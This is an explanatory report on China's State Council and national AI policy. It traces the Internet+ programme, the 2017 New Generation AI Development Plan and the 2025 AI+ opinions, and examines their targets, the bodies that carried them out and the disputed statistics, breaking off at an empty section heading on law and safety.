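# China's State Council and national AI policy, from the 2017 plan to AI+

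## What the State Council is and how its policy documents take effect

The State Council (国务院) is the cabinet of the People's Republic of China and the country's highest executive body. The premier heads it, and it directs the national ministries and the governments of every province, city and county. Its documents usually set out national policy on artificial intelligence. In 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals up to 2030, and in August 2025 it issued the "AI+" opinions, a set of instructions for spreading AI through the economy and public services. An AI law has been on the legislative agenda since 2023, but the legislature had not passed one by early November 2026.

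Ministries, provinces and companies plan their budgets around documents like the 2017 plan and the AI+ opinions, although neither is a law and Chinese courts do not enforce them. They do so because of the chain of command inside the Chinese state.

### The cabinet, the Party and the legislature

The State Council Organic Law, which governs China's cabinet, has only 20 articles. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, revised it in March 2024 by 2,883 votes to 8, and Changhao (2024) then translated and annotated it in *NPC 2024*. The State Council's members are the premier, the vice-premiers, the state councillors (senior members who each oversee particular fields), the heads of the ministries and commissions, the central bank governor, the auditor-general and the secretary-general. All of them meet to discuss the most important matters, such as the government's yearly work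 report. A smaller executive meeting of the premier, vice-premiers, state councillors and secretary-general discusses draft laws, draft regulations and other important business. In May 2026 the State Council listed eight people in this smaller group: Premier Li Qiang, four vice-premiers and three state councillors, one of whom was also secretary-general.

According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026), Premier Li chaired a State Council study session on AI on 11 February 2026, where Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave a briefing. Li asked for large-scale commercial use, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, and improvements to AI laws, standards and ethical guidelines. A study session makes no rules, but lower-level officials learn from it what the premier cares about.

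The Communist Party stands above the cabinet. Its Central Committee sets the direction, though in practice the much smaller Politburo and its Standing Committee do so. Party commissions for fields such as cybersecurity bring Party leaders and ministers together to steer policy. The 2024 revision wrote into statute the cabinet's duty to uphold Party leadership and carry out the Central Committee's decisions. Changhao considers this more symbolic than practical, because the Party already dominated the cabinet.

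The journalist Vanessa Cai reported that Li Qiang told colleagues at the new cabinet's first full meeting, in March 2023, to be good implementers of what the Party leadership decides. Observers concluded that the cabinet would have less influence on national policy. The *South China Morning Post* (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that new work rules from the same month tied the cabinet more closely to Party instructions and dropped provisions on government transparency. The legislature added a transparency principle to the statute in 2024. A State Council document on AI is therefore best read as the administrative form of a direction that Party leaders have already approved.

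Within the state hierarchy, the State Council, China's cabinet, answers to the National People's Congress (NPC). When the NPC is not in session, the council answers to the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body that passes most national laws.

### Laws, regulations, rules and opinions

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws above administrative regulations (行政法规), which the State Council issues. Those regulations prevail over departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries issue individually or jointly.

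A law is the only instrument the State Council cannot complete alone. The State Council discusses the draft at its executive meeting and, once the premier has signed the bill, sends it to the Standing Committee. The chairpersons who run the Standing Committee's agenda may first send the bill to a specialist committee or advise the State Council to revise it. Once a bill is on the agenda, the Standing Committee normally considers it at three meetings, publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment, and needs a majority of all its members to adopt it. Two meetings are enough if the parties broadly agree. If serious disagreement stalls a bill for two years, the chairpersons may end the process.

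Administrative regulations are quicker, since the State Council drafts and adopts them and the premier promulgates them by order. They may fill in the details of a law or govern matters within the State Council's constitutional powers. The legislature can also authorise the State Council to regulate first in a field reserved for the legislature, and to request a law once it has gained experience. The State Council's annual legislative work plan lists the laws and regulations it intends to prepare. Zhang (2026), in the *People's Daily*, describes a revised procedure for administrative regulations, in force since 1 July 2026, which allows faster handling of regulations that are urgent, narrow in scope and free of major disagreement. A general AI regulation would be unlikely to qualify, though a short one on a single use of AI might.

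Ministries have less power to make rules than the State Council does. A departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and without such a basis it may not add to anyone's duties or reduce anyone's rights. When a subject falls under several ministries, as AI nearly always does, they must either write the rule together or ask the State Council for a regulation.

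Plans (规划) and opinions (意见) fall outside this ranking and work as instructions from a superior. Under the Organic Law, ministries must ask the State Council for instructions on their policies and plans and report back to it. The State Council also leads local governments at every level, and it appoints and removes vice-ministers. Ministries have a statutory duty to cooperate so that the plans of the Party centre and the State Council take effect, although Changhao finds no specific mechanism in the statute for enforcing such duties. An official who ignores an opinion risks displeasing a superior and forgoes a claim on the money that comes with it.

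How much this achieves is disputed. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) assessed the 2017 plan within days of its release. In it, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Leiden, likened the plan to a Santa's list, with little on how to reach the goals beyond spending, and suspected that some passages were there only to placate rival departments. He nonetheless warned against dismissing such plans, because drafting them takes political capital and considerable resources follow. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster added that private companies held the data and could pay for the talent, so Chinese firms might well become world leaders in some applications for reasons other than the plan. Such documents are therefore hard to evaluate, because meeting a target is weak evidence that setting it had any effect.

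### Who does what in AI

Four bodies appear in nearly every AI document. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, steers central investment and coordinates policies that involve several ministries, including AI+. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research policy and ran the implementation of the 2017 plan. Triolo and Webster saw that plan as the work of a declining ministry trying to stay relevant by tying its other science programmes to AI.

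The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, which in practice means turning broad aims into lists of products and numerical targets. In a typical case, MIIT's three-year AI industry plan set measurable 2020 goals for parts of the 2017 plan. The three-year plan appears in *Translation* (2018) from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

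The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is the main author of the country's binding AI rules. As a state regulator, it can issue rules and penalise companies. The same office, under a second name, is also the working office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. This gives the CAC direct access to the Party leadership, which an ordinary ministry lacks, and helps explain why Chinese AI regulation focuses so heavily on controlling online content.

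In March 2023 the leadership reassigned responsibilities for science and data policy. A new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, took charge of science policy. A smaller MOST became its working office and gave up several functions, including high-tech industrial parks, which went to MIIT. A new National Data Administration under the NDRC took on data policy and parts of the digital economy portfolio from the NDRC itself and from the CAC.

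### "Internet+", from the cabinet down to a company

The route from a State Council opinion to a laboratory or a factory is easiest to see in an older case. In March 2015 Li Keqiang, then premier, announced an "Internet+" programme to bring the internet into industries that had made little use of it, from farming to energy. At a State Council briefing on 26 June, the NDRC's vice-chairman, Lin Nianxiu, said that the NDRC and nine other departments had been drafting the text since March, using online questionnaires and data analysis, and that the executive meeting had approved it on 24 June (State Council, 2015). Lin acknowledged that traditional firms distrusted the internet, several sectors kept newcomers out, and connections were slow and expensive.

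The State Council issued the "Internet Plus" opinions on 1 July 2015 as Document No. 40, with 11 actions, 40 tasks and 25 supporting measures. AI was the eleventh action and had three short tasks in DigiChina's English version, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015). The first was to build computing clusters for deep learning and large libraries of training data, and to bring technologies such as computer vision and speech processing to market. The second covered smart homes, cars and security products, and the third covered phones, wearable devices and robots. The AI passage has no figure or deadline of its own. When the AI+ opinions came out a decade later, the newsletter Geopolitechs noted that AI had been far down the 2015 list.

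The passage lists the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC in brackets. A note earlier in the document explains that the body listed first leads, so the NDRC led on AI. For an official, this list was probably the most important part of the passage. Elsewhere in the document, the State Council promised more central investment, put the NDRC in charge of major projects, and set up a joint conference of ministries with its own office to settle disputes. It also asked for faster work on laws covering cybersecurity, e-commerce and personal information, which the legislature passed in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The cybersecurity bill had already reached the Standing Committee in June 2015, so the opinions did not start it. The personal information law took another six years, which shows that a cabinet document can do little to speed up legislation.

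The four bodies produced a plan for the AI item ten months later. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) named the same four as joint authors and gave the headline goal as a market worth more than 100 billion yuan (about 15 billion dollars) within three years. *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation of the full text by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the ministries had added a 2018 deadline for the AI industry to match the rest of the world's overall technical level and for several Chinese firms to lead in key areas. They had also expanded the three short tasks into nine projects. The car project covered chips, in-car operating systems, high-precision maps, adaptive cruise control and automatic parking. Another project was devoted to drones and unmanned boats,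 which were absent from the AI item in 2015.

The ministries added almost nothing about responsibilities. They assigned none of the nine projects to a particular ministry and asked departments and regions to clarify the division of work among themselves through the joint conference. The plan names funding channels, including the central budget, special construction funds and national research programmes, but gives no amounts.

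The plan often uses the word 安全, which means both safety and security, mostly in the sense of protection from attack. The ministries wanted cybersecurity products, standards for cybersecurity and privacy, and image and biometric recognition for policing public places. The plan also mentions protection from accidents involving cars and drones. In 2016 the ministries treated AI as an industry to build. They set no general duty to test AI systems before release, and the plan does not discuss harm from AI as such.

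Documents one level further down are more detailed still. The 2016 plan called for a separate programme on smart hardware, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued one jointly with another ministry later that year. *智能硬件产业创新发展专项行动（2016-2018年）* (2016), a "special action" for the smart hardware industry, set goals for 2018 of an industry of more than 500 billion yuan and over 30 percent of the world market. The parent plan had aimed for an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. The two figures can't be added together or treated as shares of one another, because smart hardware includes watches, dashboard cameras and factory sensors. Targets in Chinese policy documents often depend on how broadly the drafters defined the category.

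The 2015 opinions told provinces and cities to write plans suited to local conditions and to avoid "blind construction and duplicate investment", a familiar problem when every city chases the same industry. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市“互联网+”行动计划* (2015), the city's Internet+ plan, is dated 12 August 2015, six weeks after the opinions. It cites Document No. 40 as its basis, lists AI among the technologies to promote, and sets goals for 2020, whereas the State Council had used 2018 and 2025. The plan came nine months before the ministries finished their AI plan. Local governments act on State Council policy and do not necessarily wait for the details.

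Companies received no orders. Lin had told reporters that the market should play the decisive role and that the government's job was to clear barriers and create good conditions. Money, status and access to state projects attracted firms. In February 2017 the NDRC approved a national engineering laboratory for deep learning led by the search company Baidu, according to Meng's *China's first 'deep learning lab' intensifies challenge to US*. It was one of 19 such laboratories in that round, according to Synced's *Baidu leads China's Construction of the Upcoming National Engineering Laboratory* (2017), an article originally written by Baidu. The 2016 plan had called for national engineering laboratories and deep-learning research, and the NDRC had led on both the plan and the approval, so the two are probably connected, though this is unproven. Baidu was already one of China's largest investors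 in the technology and would surely have pursued deep learning without the national laboratory title.

Five months after that approval, and before the 2018 deadline, the State Council took AI out of the Internet+ programme and gave it a separate national plan.

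## The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council finished the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July as Document No. 35. MOST, the science ministry, led the work, and Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, played a large part in the drafting. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) had argued that the field was entering a second stage. The plan made all five of his themes research priorities: big data, crowd intelligence, "cross-media" systems that combine text, sound and images, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous machines.

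In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, which drew worldwide attention to AI. Chinese economic growth had meanwhile slowed to about 6.5 percent a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the leadership saw AI as a field where state direction could help close the technological gap with the United States. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, trailed in high-end chips, and had far too few top specialists. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, denied that China meant to challenge any other country's standing.

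### Three steps to 2030

The plan's final and best-known goal is for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in overall AI technology and application. By 2025, it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies, and AI was to become the main force behind industrial upgrading. Each step has an output target for the "core AI industry" and a much larger one for "related industries".

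| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Implied growth of the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | depends on the 2017 baseline |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | about 22 percent a year from 2020 |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | about 20 percent a year from 2025 |

The figures for related industries imply growth of about 38 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 15 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. The plan evidently expected AI to spread fastest before 2025.

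Estimates of the size of China's AI industry in 2017 differ too much to describe the same industry. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, puts it at about 15 billion yuan, which means the 2020 target required a tenfold rise in three years. A conference document reported in Xinhua's *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018) put 2017 output above 70 billion yuan, in which case growth of about 29 percent a year would have been enough. At about the same time, Asia Times gave an official figure of 26 billion yuan for the core industry of Guangdong province alone.

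### Offices, projects and chosen firms

A leading group for science and technology reform, one of the small bodies through which Xi Jinping steers policy, oversaw the plan. MOST handled the daily work. On 15 November 2017, MOST opened an implementation office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and announced a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee under Pan. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 17 academicians and five people from industry. CSET found Chinese press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended, a work conference in February 2019, so the members may have mattered more as individuals than as a body.

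The State Council organised research under the label "1+N". The "1" was a new national megaproject for basic theory and shared technology, and the "N" were existing programmes in chips, supercomputing, brain science, quantum computing and robotics, which now had to include AI. The plan contains no budget for either.

The first topic in the megaproject's 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, was neural networks modelled on the structure of the brain, with at least a million neurons and a tenfold cut in the labelled data they need. In the same year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and scale turned out to matter far more than likeness to the brain. The five priorities of 2017 did not single out large language models.

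In November 2017, MOST also picked four companies to build "open innovation platforms": Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. SenseTime followed in 2018 for computer vision. *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (Zhao, 2019) reported that ten more companies joined in August 2019, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the surveillance-equipment maker Hikvision.

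DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) says the first five firms received space to test vehicles and access to city infrastructure, public medical data, the court system and surveillance systems. In return, the firms had to share data and open-source software, help smaller companies and report to MOST every year. Tencent's platform, for example, worked with a Shenzhen hospital centre to screen residents for eye damage from diabetes. Such access was probably worth more to a company than a grant, because only the state could give it.

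Cities could also apply to become AI pilot zones. Beijing became the first in February 2019, and there were 11 by March 2020, according to CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020). Central and local governments offered the zones money and favourable local rules, and expected practical uses of AI in return. The Ministry of Science and Technology chose places where the industry was already strong, such as Hefei, the home of iFlytek, which it picked for speech technology and robotics. Comparing the zones' later growth with that of other cities is therefore a poor way to measure the policy's effect.

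MIIT, the industry ministry, issued an action plan for 2018–2020 that covers eight groups of products. In DigiChina's translation, face-recognition systems were to detect more than 97 percent of faces in busy scenes by 2020 and identify more than 90 percent correctly. Chinese speech recognition was to average 96 percent accuracy, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85 percent. MIIT did not specify a test for these figures, although accuracy in speech recognition and translation varies a great deal with the material. For medical imaging, it called for a detection rate above 95 percent and false negatives below 1 percent. On the usual definitions, the first target is redundant because a system that misses less than 1 percent of cases detects more than 99 percent of them.

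The chip target, 128 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, was more concrete and was about what Nvidia's V100 already delivered in 2017. MIIT then invited companies to compete for the tasks. CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*, a translation of the ministry's 2018 notice, covers 16 application areas and includes the forms that firms had to fill in.

A short chapter of the State Council's plan covers military-civil integration. It provides for shared research, platforms and standards, and for the use of AI in command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

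### Law, ethics and safety

The State Council addressed risk more fully than the ministries had in 2016. It wrote that AI could disrupt employment, privacy, social ethics and international relations, and it set governance goals for each of the plan's three steps. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms for AI, along with policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025 it was to have its first AI laws and be able to assess and control the safety of AI systems. A fuller body of law was due by 2030. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, in Creemers and colleagues, called this attention to regulation unusually foresighted.

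One of the two detailed sections near the end of the plan covers law and ethics. The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability, a way to trace decisions and hold people accountable, and early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. It also wanted a code of conduct for AI product designers, emergency plans, and international work on "robot alienation", which apparently means the danger that robots depart from their intended purpose.

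The other section sets out two tiers of supervision. Designers are accountable for what they build, and regulators monitor how others apply it. Supervision was to cover algorithms from design to use. Evaluators were to assess a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand the reasons for its output). The State Council asked for test methods, a shared testing platform and safety certification. It wanted immediate attention to employment and treated effects on social ethics as the long-term concern.

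These are sensible headings for a safety regime, but the plan adds little detail to them. The State Council told the leading group to promote AI legislation, but it did not name a ministry to test systems, set a threshold for unacceptable risk or give anyone the power to stop a release. Much of the document uses 安全 in its other sense, security, and treats AI as a tool for protecting the state. One chapter promotes video analysis, biometric identification and police products, and the introduction recommends using AI to detect changes in the public's mood early enough to preserve social stability.

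The ethics work came first, with MOST forming a National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in early 2019 under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University who also sat on the Strategic Advisory Committee. That June, the committee published eight governance principles titled "Developing Responsible AI". They cover harmony with human values, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and "agile governance", which means adjusting rules as the technology changes and looking ahead to the risks of more advanced systems.

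The committee's Ethical Norms for New Generation AI followed in September 2021, with six general requirements and 18 specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The most concrete passage, on human control, allows people to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction with it or halt a system at any time. This is close to what AI safety researchers mean by keeping a system open to correction. But neither document carries a penalty, and users could not complain to the committee if a provider ignored the norms.

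On paper, the 2019 principles met the 2020 goal for ethics. By the end of 2025, China had binding rules on algorithms and generative AI but no general AI law. The CAC, the internet regulator, led the work on those rules, outside MOST's structures.

### The record against the 2020 and 2025 goals

China beat every output target by a wide margin. Xinhua (2021) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, put the industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, twice the goal. MOST put it above 500 billion yuan in 2022, according to Asia News Network's *China plans 18 AI hubs to spur socioeconomic development* (2023), so the country passed the 2025 target at least three years early. The minister of industry put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan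 in 2025* (2026). This is three times the target for that year and already above the 2030 target. Growth from 2020 to 2025 works out at about 32 percent a year, compared with 22 percent in the plan.

These results are less certain than their size suggests. CAICT's numbers imply about 263 billion yuan for 2019, while iiMedia Research's market study *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020) puts the core industry at just over 51 billion for the same year. By iiMedia's estimate, output would have had to triple in twelve months to reach the 2020 goal.

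The latest growth figures are also inconsistent. CAICT put the industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to EHangzhou's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) gives growth of 40 percent, but a rise from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion is one third. Rounding could explain the difference, because officials state each total only as "more than" a given figure. It does not explain why a page from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cites the statistics bureau for an expected total of 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026, a year later, with growth of nearly 30 percent.

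This stems from the lack of a settled definition of the AI industry. Nine years after the plan, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) wrote in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* that China urgently needed a system for measuring the industry. One of the three is from the National Bureau of Statistics' research institute. Their proposal counts chip manufacturing, basic software and robots, but also e-books, online music, films and games. To find more firms, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "computer", "database" and "blockchain".

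Zhu and colleagues tried the method on one region and found that revenue grew 11.6 percent in 2024 while profits fell 2.1 percent. CAICT's national growth figure for the same year was 24 percent. One region is weak evidence about the whole country, but the gap shows how much growth figures depend on who compiles them. Zhu and colleagues also postponed measuring industries that only apply AI. These are roughly the plan's "related industries", so there is no agreed statistic for judging whether its targets of 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan are met.

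Research is easier to judge, at least by volume. In 2017 the State Council ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents. By 2022, according to MOST, China was first in patent applications, papers and citations. Volume is a poor measure of original theory, the weakness the State Council had worried about.

The official count of models also ignores quality. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) credits the country with 1,509 of the 3,755 large models released worldwide. Better evidence came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The 2025 goal was to lead the world in some technologies, and China had a good claim to have done so in openly available models.

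However, DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips, and the plan fell short in hardware. Stockholm School of Economics' *China's AI Ecosystem* (2022) lists a lack of home-grown core tools and a shortage of talent among the country's main problems. An official call for projects, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, asks for training chips that reach at least 90 percent of the computing performance of advanced foreign ones by 2027, which suggests that Chinese chips were still behind. The State Council had listed high-end chips and underlying algorithms as weaknesses in 2017. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), an MIIT official still named both as areas for breakthroughs in December 2026.

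AI also probably did not become the main force behind industrial upgrading by 2025. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that the country is worse at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it, citing slow adoption of earlier information technologies and a shortage of skilled workers. According to MIIT's own figures, only just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI at the end of 2025.

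### How much the plan caused

Much of the growth would have come without the plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The Carnegie Endowment puts China's share of worldwide AI equity investment at 48 percent in 2017, a year that was more than half over when the plan came out. DigiChina judged that the open platforms would probably have appeared without central planning, since leading firms elsewhere were building similar ones. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and dates from 2023, so MOST could not have picked it in any of its selections up to 2019.

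The plan's influence is easier to see in areas where the state's permission was required. Companies needed the state to give them access to court files and hospital records. Universities needed approval for new degrees, and in March 2019, after the State Council had called for AI to become an academic subject, the Ministry of Education let the first 35 offer an undergraduate AI major. These effects are real, but it is hard to estimate what share of the 1.2 trillion yuan they account for.

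Western analysts have disagreed about the plan since its first weeks, and some saw it as a master plan for dominance. A report carried by WITA (2019), a Washington trade association, called the plan the centrepiece of a national strategy and listed the domination of global AI markets among its goals. Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, thought sustained focus and funding might let China overtake the United States. Johnson (2025) rejected the view that Chinese AI policy is merely pragmatic, citing central directives since 2018 on control of core technologies and Xi's call in April 2025 to win the advantage in AI.

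The text partly supports this reading. The State Council referred to first-mover advantage, national security and the "commanding heights" of the technology. But market domination is the report's phrase, and DigiChina's translation contains no such goal.

Other analysts treat the plan as a signal, with local governments and firms working out the details themselves. Rogier Creemers compared it to a wish list. He said it was an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because Chinese officials were mainly concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

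The best evidence for this side comes from the provinces. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that more than 20 of them had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. Jiangsu province's economic and information technology commission published one that May to carry out both the State Council's plan and MIIT's. Yet Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the central government did. Local targets for 2020 also added up to 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target of about 150 billion, which suggests that Beijing was not dividing a national target among local governments. Local governments were competing for attention and investment, and they had the money to do so, since by 2015–2016 they accounted for 59 percent of public spending on science and technology.

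Some of the bids lacked substance. Tianjin announced a $15 billion AI fund, which foreign observers compared with US federal research budgets. According to Nesta, the sum wasn't annual, wasn't reserved for research, and didn't represent actual spending.

The evidence therefore favours the second reading of how the policy worked. Johnson's quotations show what the leadership wants, but not whether it could direct thousands of firms and local governments towards it. The leadership came closest to doing so in surveillance. Four of the 15 platform companies, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision, sold systems for recognising people on camera, and in that field the state set the goals, opened its own networks and bought the systems.

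## The 2025 AI+ opinions

The 2017 plan measured success mainly by the output of AI companies. The AI+ opinions set targets for how widely everyone else uses AI, but did not explain how to measure that use.

### How AI+ became policy

The name "AI+" first appeared in the government work report of 5 March 2024. Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) reported the news in a single sentence. A day later, the consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Beijing teases new AI Plus initiative in Government Work Report* (2024) that it had never heard the term before. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, instead dates the launch to the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2024, where Party leaders set economic priorities for the coming year. The announcement clearly came in March, though the conference may have given the initiative more weight.

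DeepSeek released R1 after both dates, so its success did not start AI+, but it did change how officials treated AI companies. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the CAC largely blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023, then made companies wait months for what amounted to a licence. He writes that the process became easier in 2024, but the government fully embraced these companies only after DeepSeek's breakthrough. The 2025 work report renewed the commitment to AI+. Chen Changsheng, who helped lead its drafting, said the aim was to combine China's digital capabilities with its manufacturing and large market, according to the briefing *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*.

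The State Council finished the opinions on 21 August 2025 and released them five days later. Sheehan says the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, wrote them.

### Six fields and eight supports

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) covers six fields. In science, the State Council wants large models for research, along with open datasets. In industry, it wants AI at every stage from design and pilot testing to production and service. In consumption, it promotes AI phones, connected cars and household robots. In public wellbeing, it wants to steer innovation towards areas that create many jobs. In governance, it wants AI to help run and supervise public tenders. In global cooperation, it offers to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

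The opinions devote only a sentence or two to jobs, but they were the highest-level Chinese document Sheehan had seen that directly addressed unemployment from AI. In CSET's translation, officials are to use AI to assess risks to employment, while in Sheehan's they are to assess the risks that AI applications pose to employment. Sheehan's version fits better with the rest of the sentence, which is about softening the effect on jobs.

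Sheehan also points out that the State Council does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Some analysts suspect that the public focus on applications hides a programme to build AGI. Sheehan can't rule this out, but thinks a campaign of this size shows that the Party probably prioritises applications.

The eight supports are better models, data, computing power, conditions for applying AI, open source, talent, policy and law, and security. On open source, the State Council wants projects with international influence, and it wants universities to count contributions to open projects towards students' credits and staff recognition. Open models suit a policy of wide adoption because a hospital or factory can download one and adapt it on its own machines. By mid-2026, DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot had released open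 models with around a trillion parameters, and Chinese teams had built the six most-used models on a leading global ranking, according to the state broadcaster's report *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (央视新闻, 2026). DeepSeek was already publishing its models before the opinions were issued, so the State Council was endorsing an existing strength.

For computing power, the State Council wants better Chinese chips and the software to run on them, very large computing clusters, and closer planning of data centres and electricity supply. This includes an older programme to build data centres in western China, where land and power are cheap. The same broadcast puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second) in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. This total is difficult to compare with foreign figures because chips calculate faster at lower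 numerical precision, and the broadcast doesn't state the precision used. Operators had also opened the first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with Chinese technology.

The passage on data may matter most for companies that train models. The State Council wants property and copyright rules "adapted to AI development", the lawful release of publicly funded copyrighted works, and ways to pay data owners according to what their data contributes. Chinese courts had given mixed rulings on copyright and AI, and Sheehan reads the passage as encouraging judges to give AI companies more leeway. Such a change would cost the state almost nothing. By June 2026 China had more than 120,000 "high-quality" datasets, but this count doesn't measure their quality or whether anyone uses them.

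### What 70 percent would mean

The State Council's best-known targets are a penetration rate (普及率) above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The rate applies to "new generation" smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The Chinese original adds 等 ("and others") after these two, so the list is open-ended. CSET's translators left this out and translated 普及率 as "penetration rate" for 2027 but "adoption rate" for 2030, so readers could mistake one measure for two.

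The State Council does not say what the percentage is a share of. Singer describes it as a share of large parts of the economy, and some press reports called it a share of the population. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether it covered the six fields or the whole economy. They disagreed, and most said the text was unclear.

Official figures from 2026 show how much depends on the answer.

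| What is counted | Latest official figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in "key industries" | over 80% | reported December 2026 |
| People who use generative AI | over 50% (over 700 million) | mid-2026 |
| Internet users who bought smart hardware online in the past six months | 38.7% | first half of 2026 |
| Key manufacturing tasks that use AI, in larger manufacturers | 34.2% | first half of 2026 |
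| Larger manufacturers that use any AI | over 30% | September 2026 |
| Larger manufacturers that use large models | 10.6% | September 2026 |

The figures for people and hardware come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state research body. The manufacturing figures come from Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026). The highest figure is the NDRC's, reported in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). China met the 2027 target more than a year early by the NDRC's measure, but it is less than a sixth of the way there by the share of manufacturers using large models.

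Xinhua does not list the "key industries" or explain the calculation. A rate above 80 percent would be easy to reach if an industry counted once some of its firms used AI. The rate for individuals also depends on the base used, since 700 million users are about half of China's population but more than 60 percent of its roughly 1.1 billion internet users.

Device penetration is even harder to measure. Companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to Economic Daily, but calculating a penetration rate also requires the number of older devices still in use and a definition of "new generation". A strict definition would give a very low figure. The first seven generative AI services that run directly on phones completed registration with the CAC only in July 2026, and three more followed in September, according to *7亿用户之后* (2026), an article in the industry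 newspaper 人民邮电报. None of the figures in the table includes agents, although the State Council named them in the target.

Sheehan thinks the targets are nearly impossible to meet and that their loose wording shows they are mostly gestures. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, similarly reads them as signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort (Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*). Local officials have copied the numbers anyway. Chongqing's AI+ action plan of December 2025 promises over 70 percent by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and over 80 percent by 2027. The city's plan for 2026–2030 sets the same 90 percent target for 2030 as the State Council (重庆市人民政府, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, 2026).

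### Law and safety

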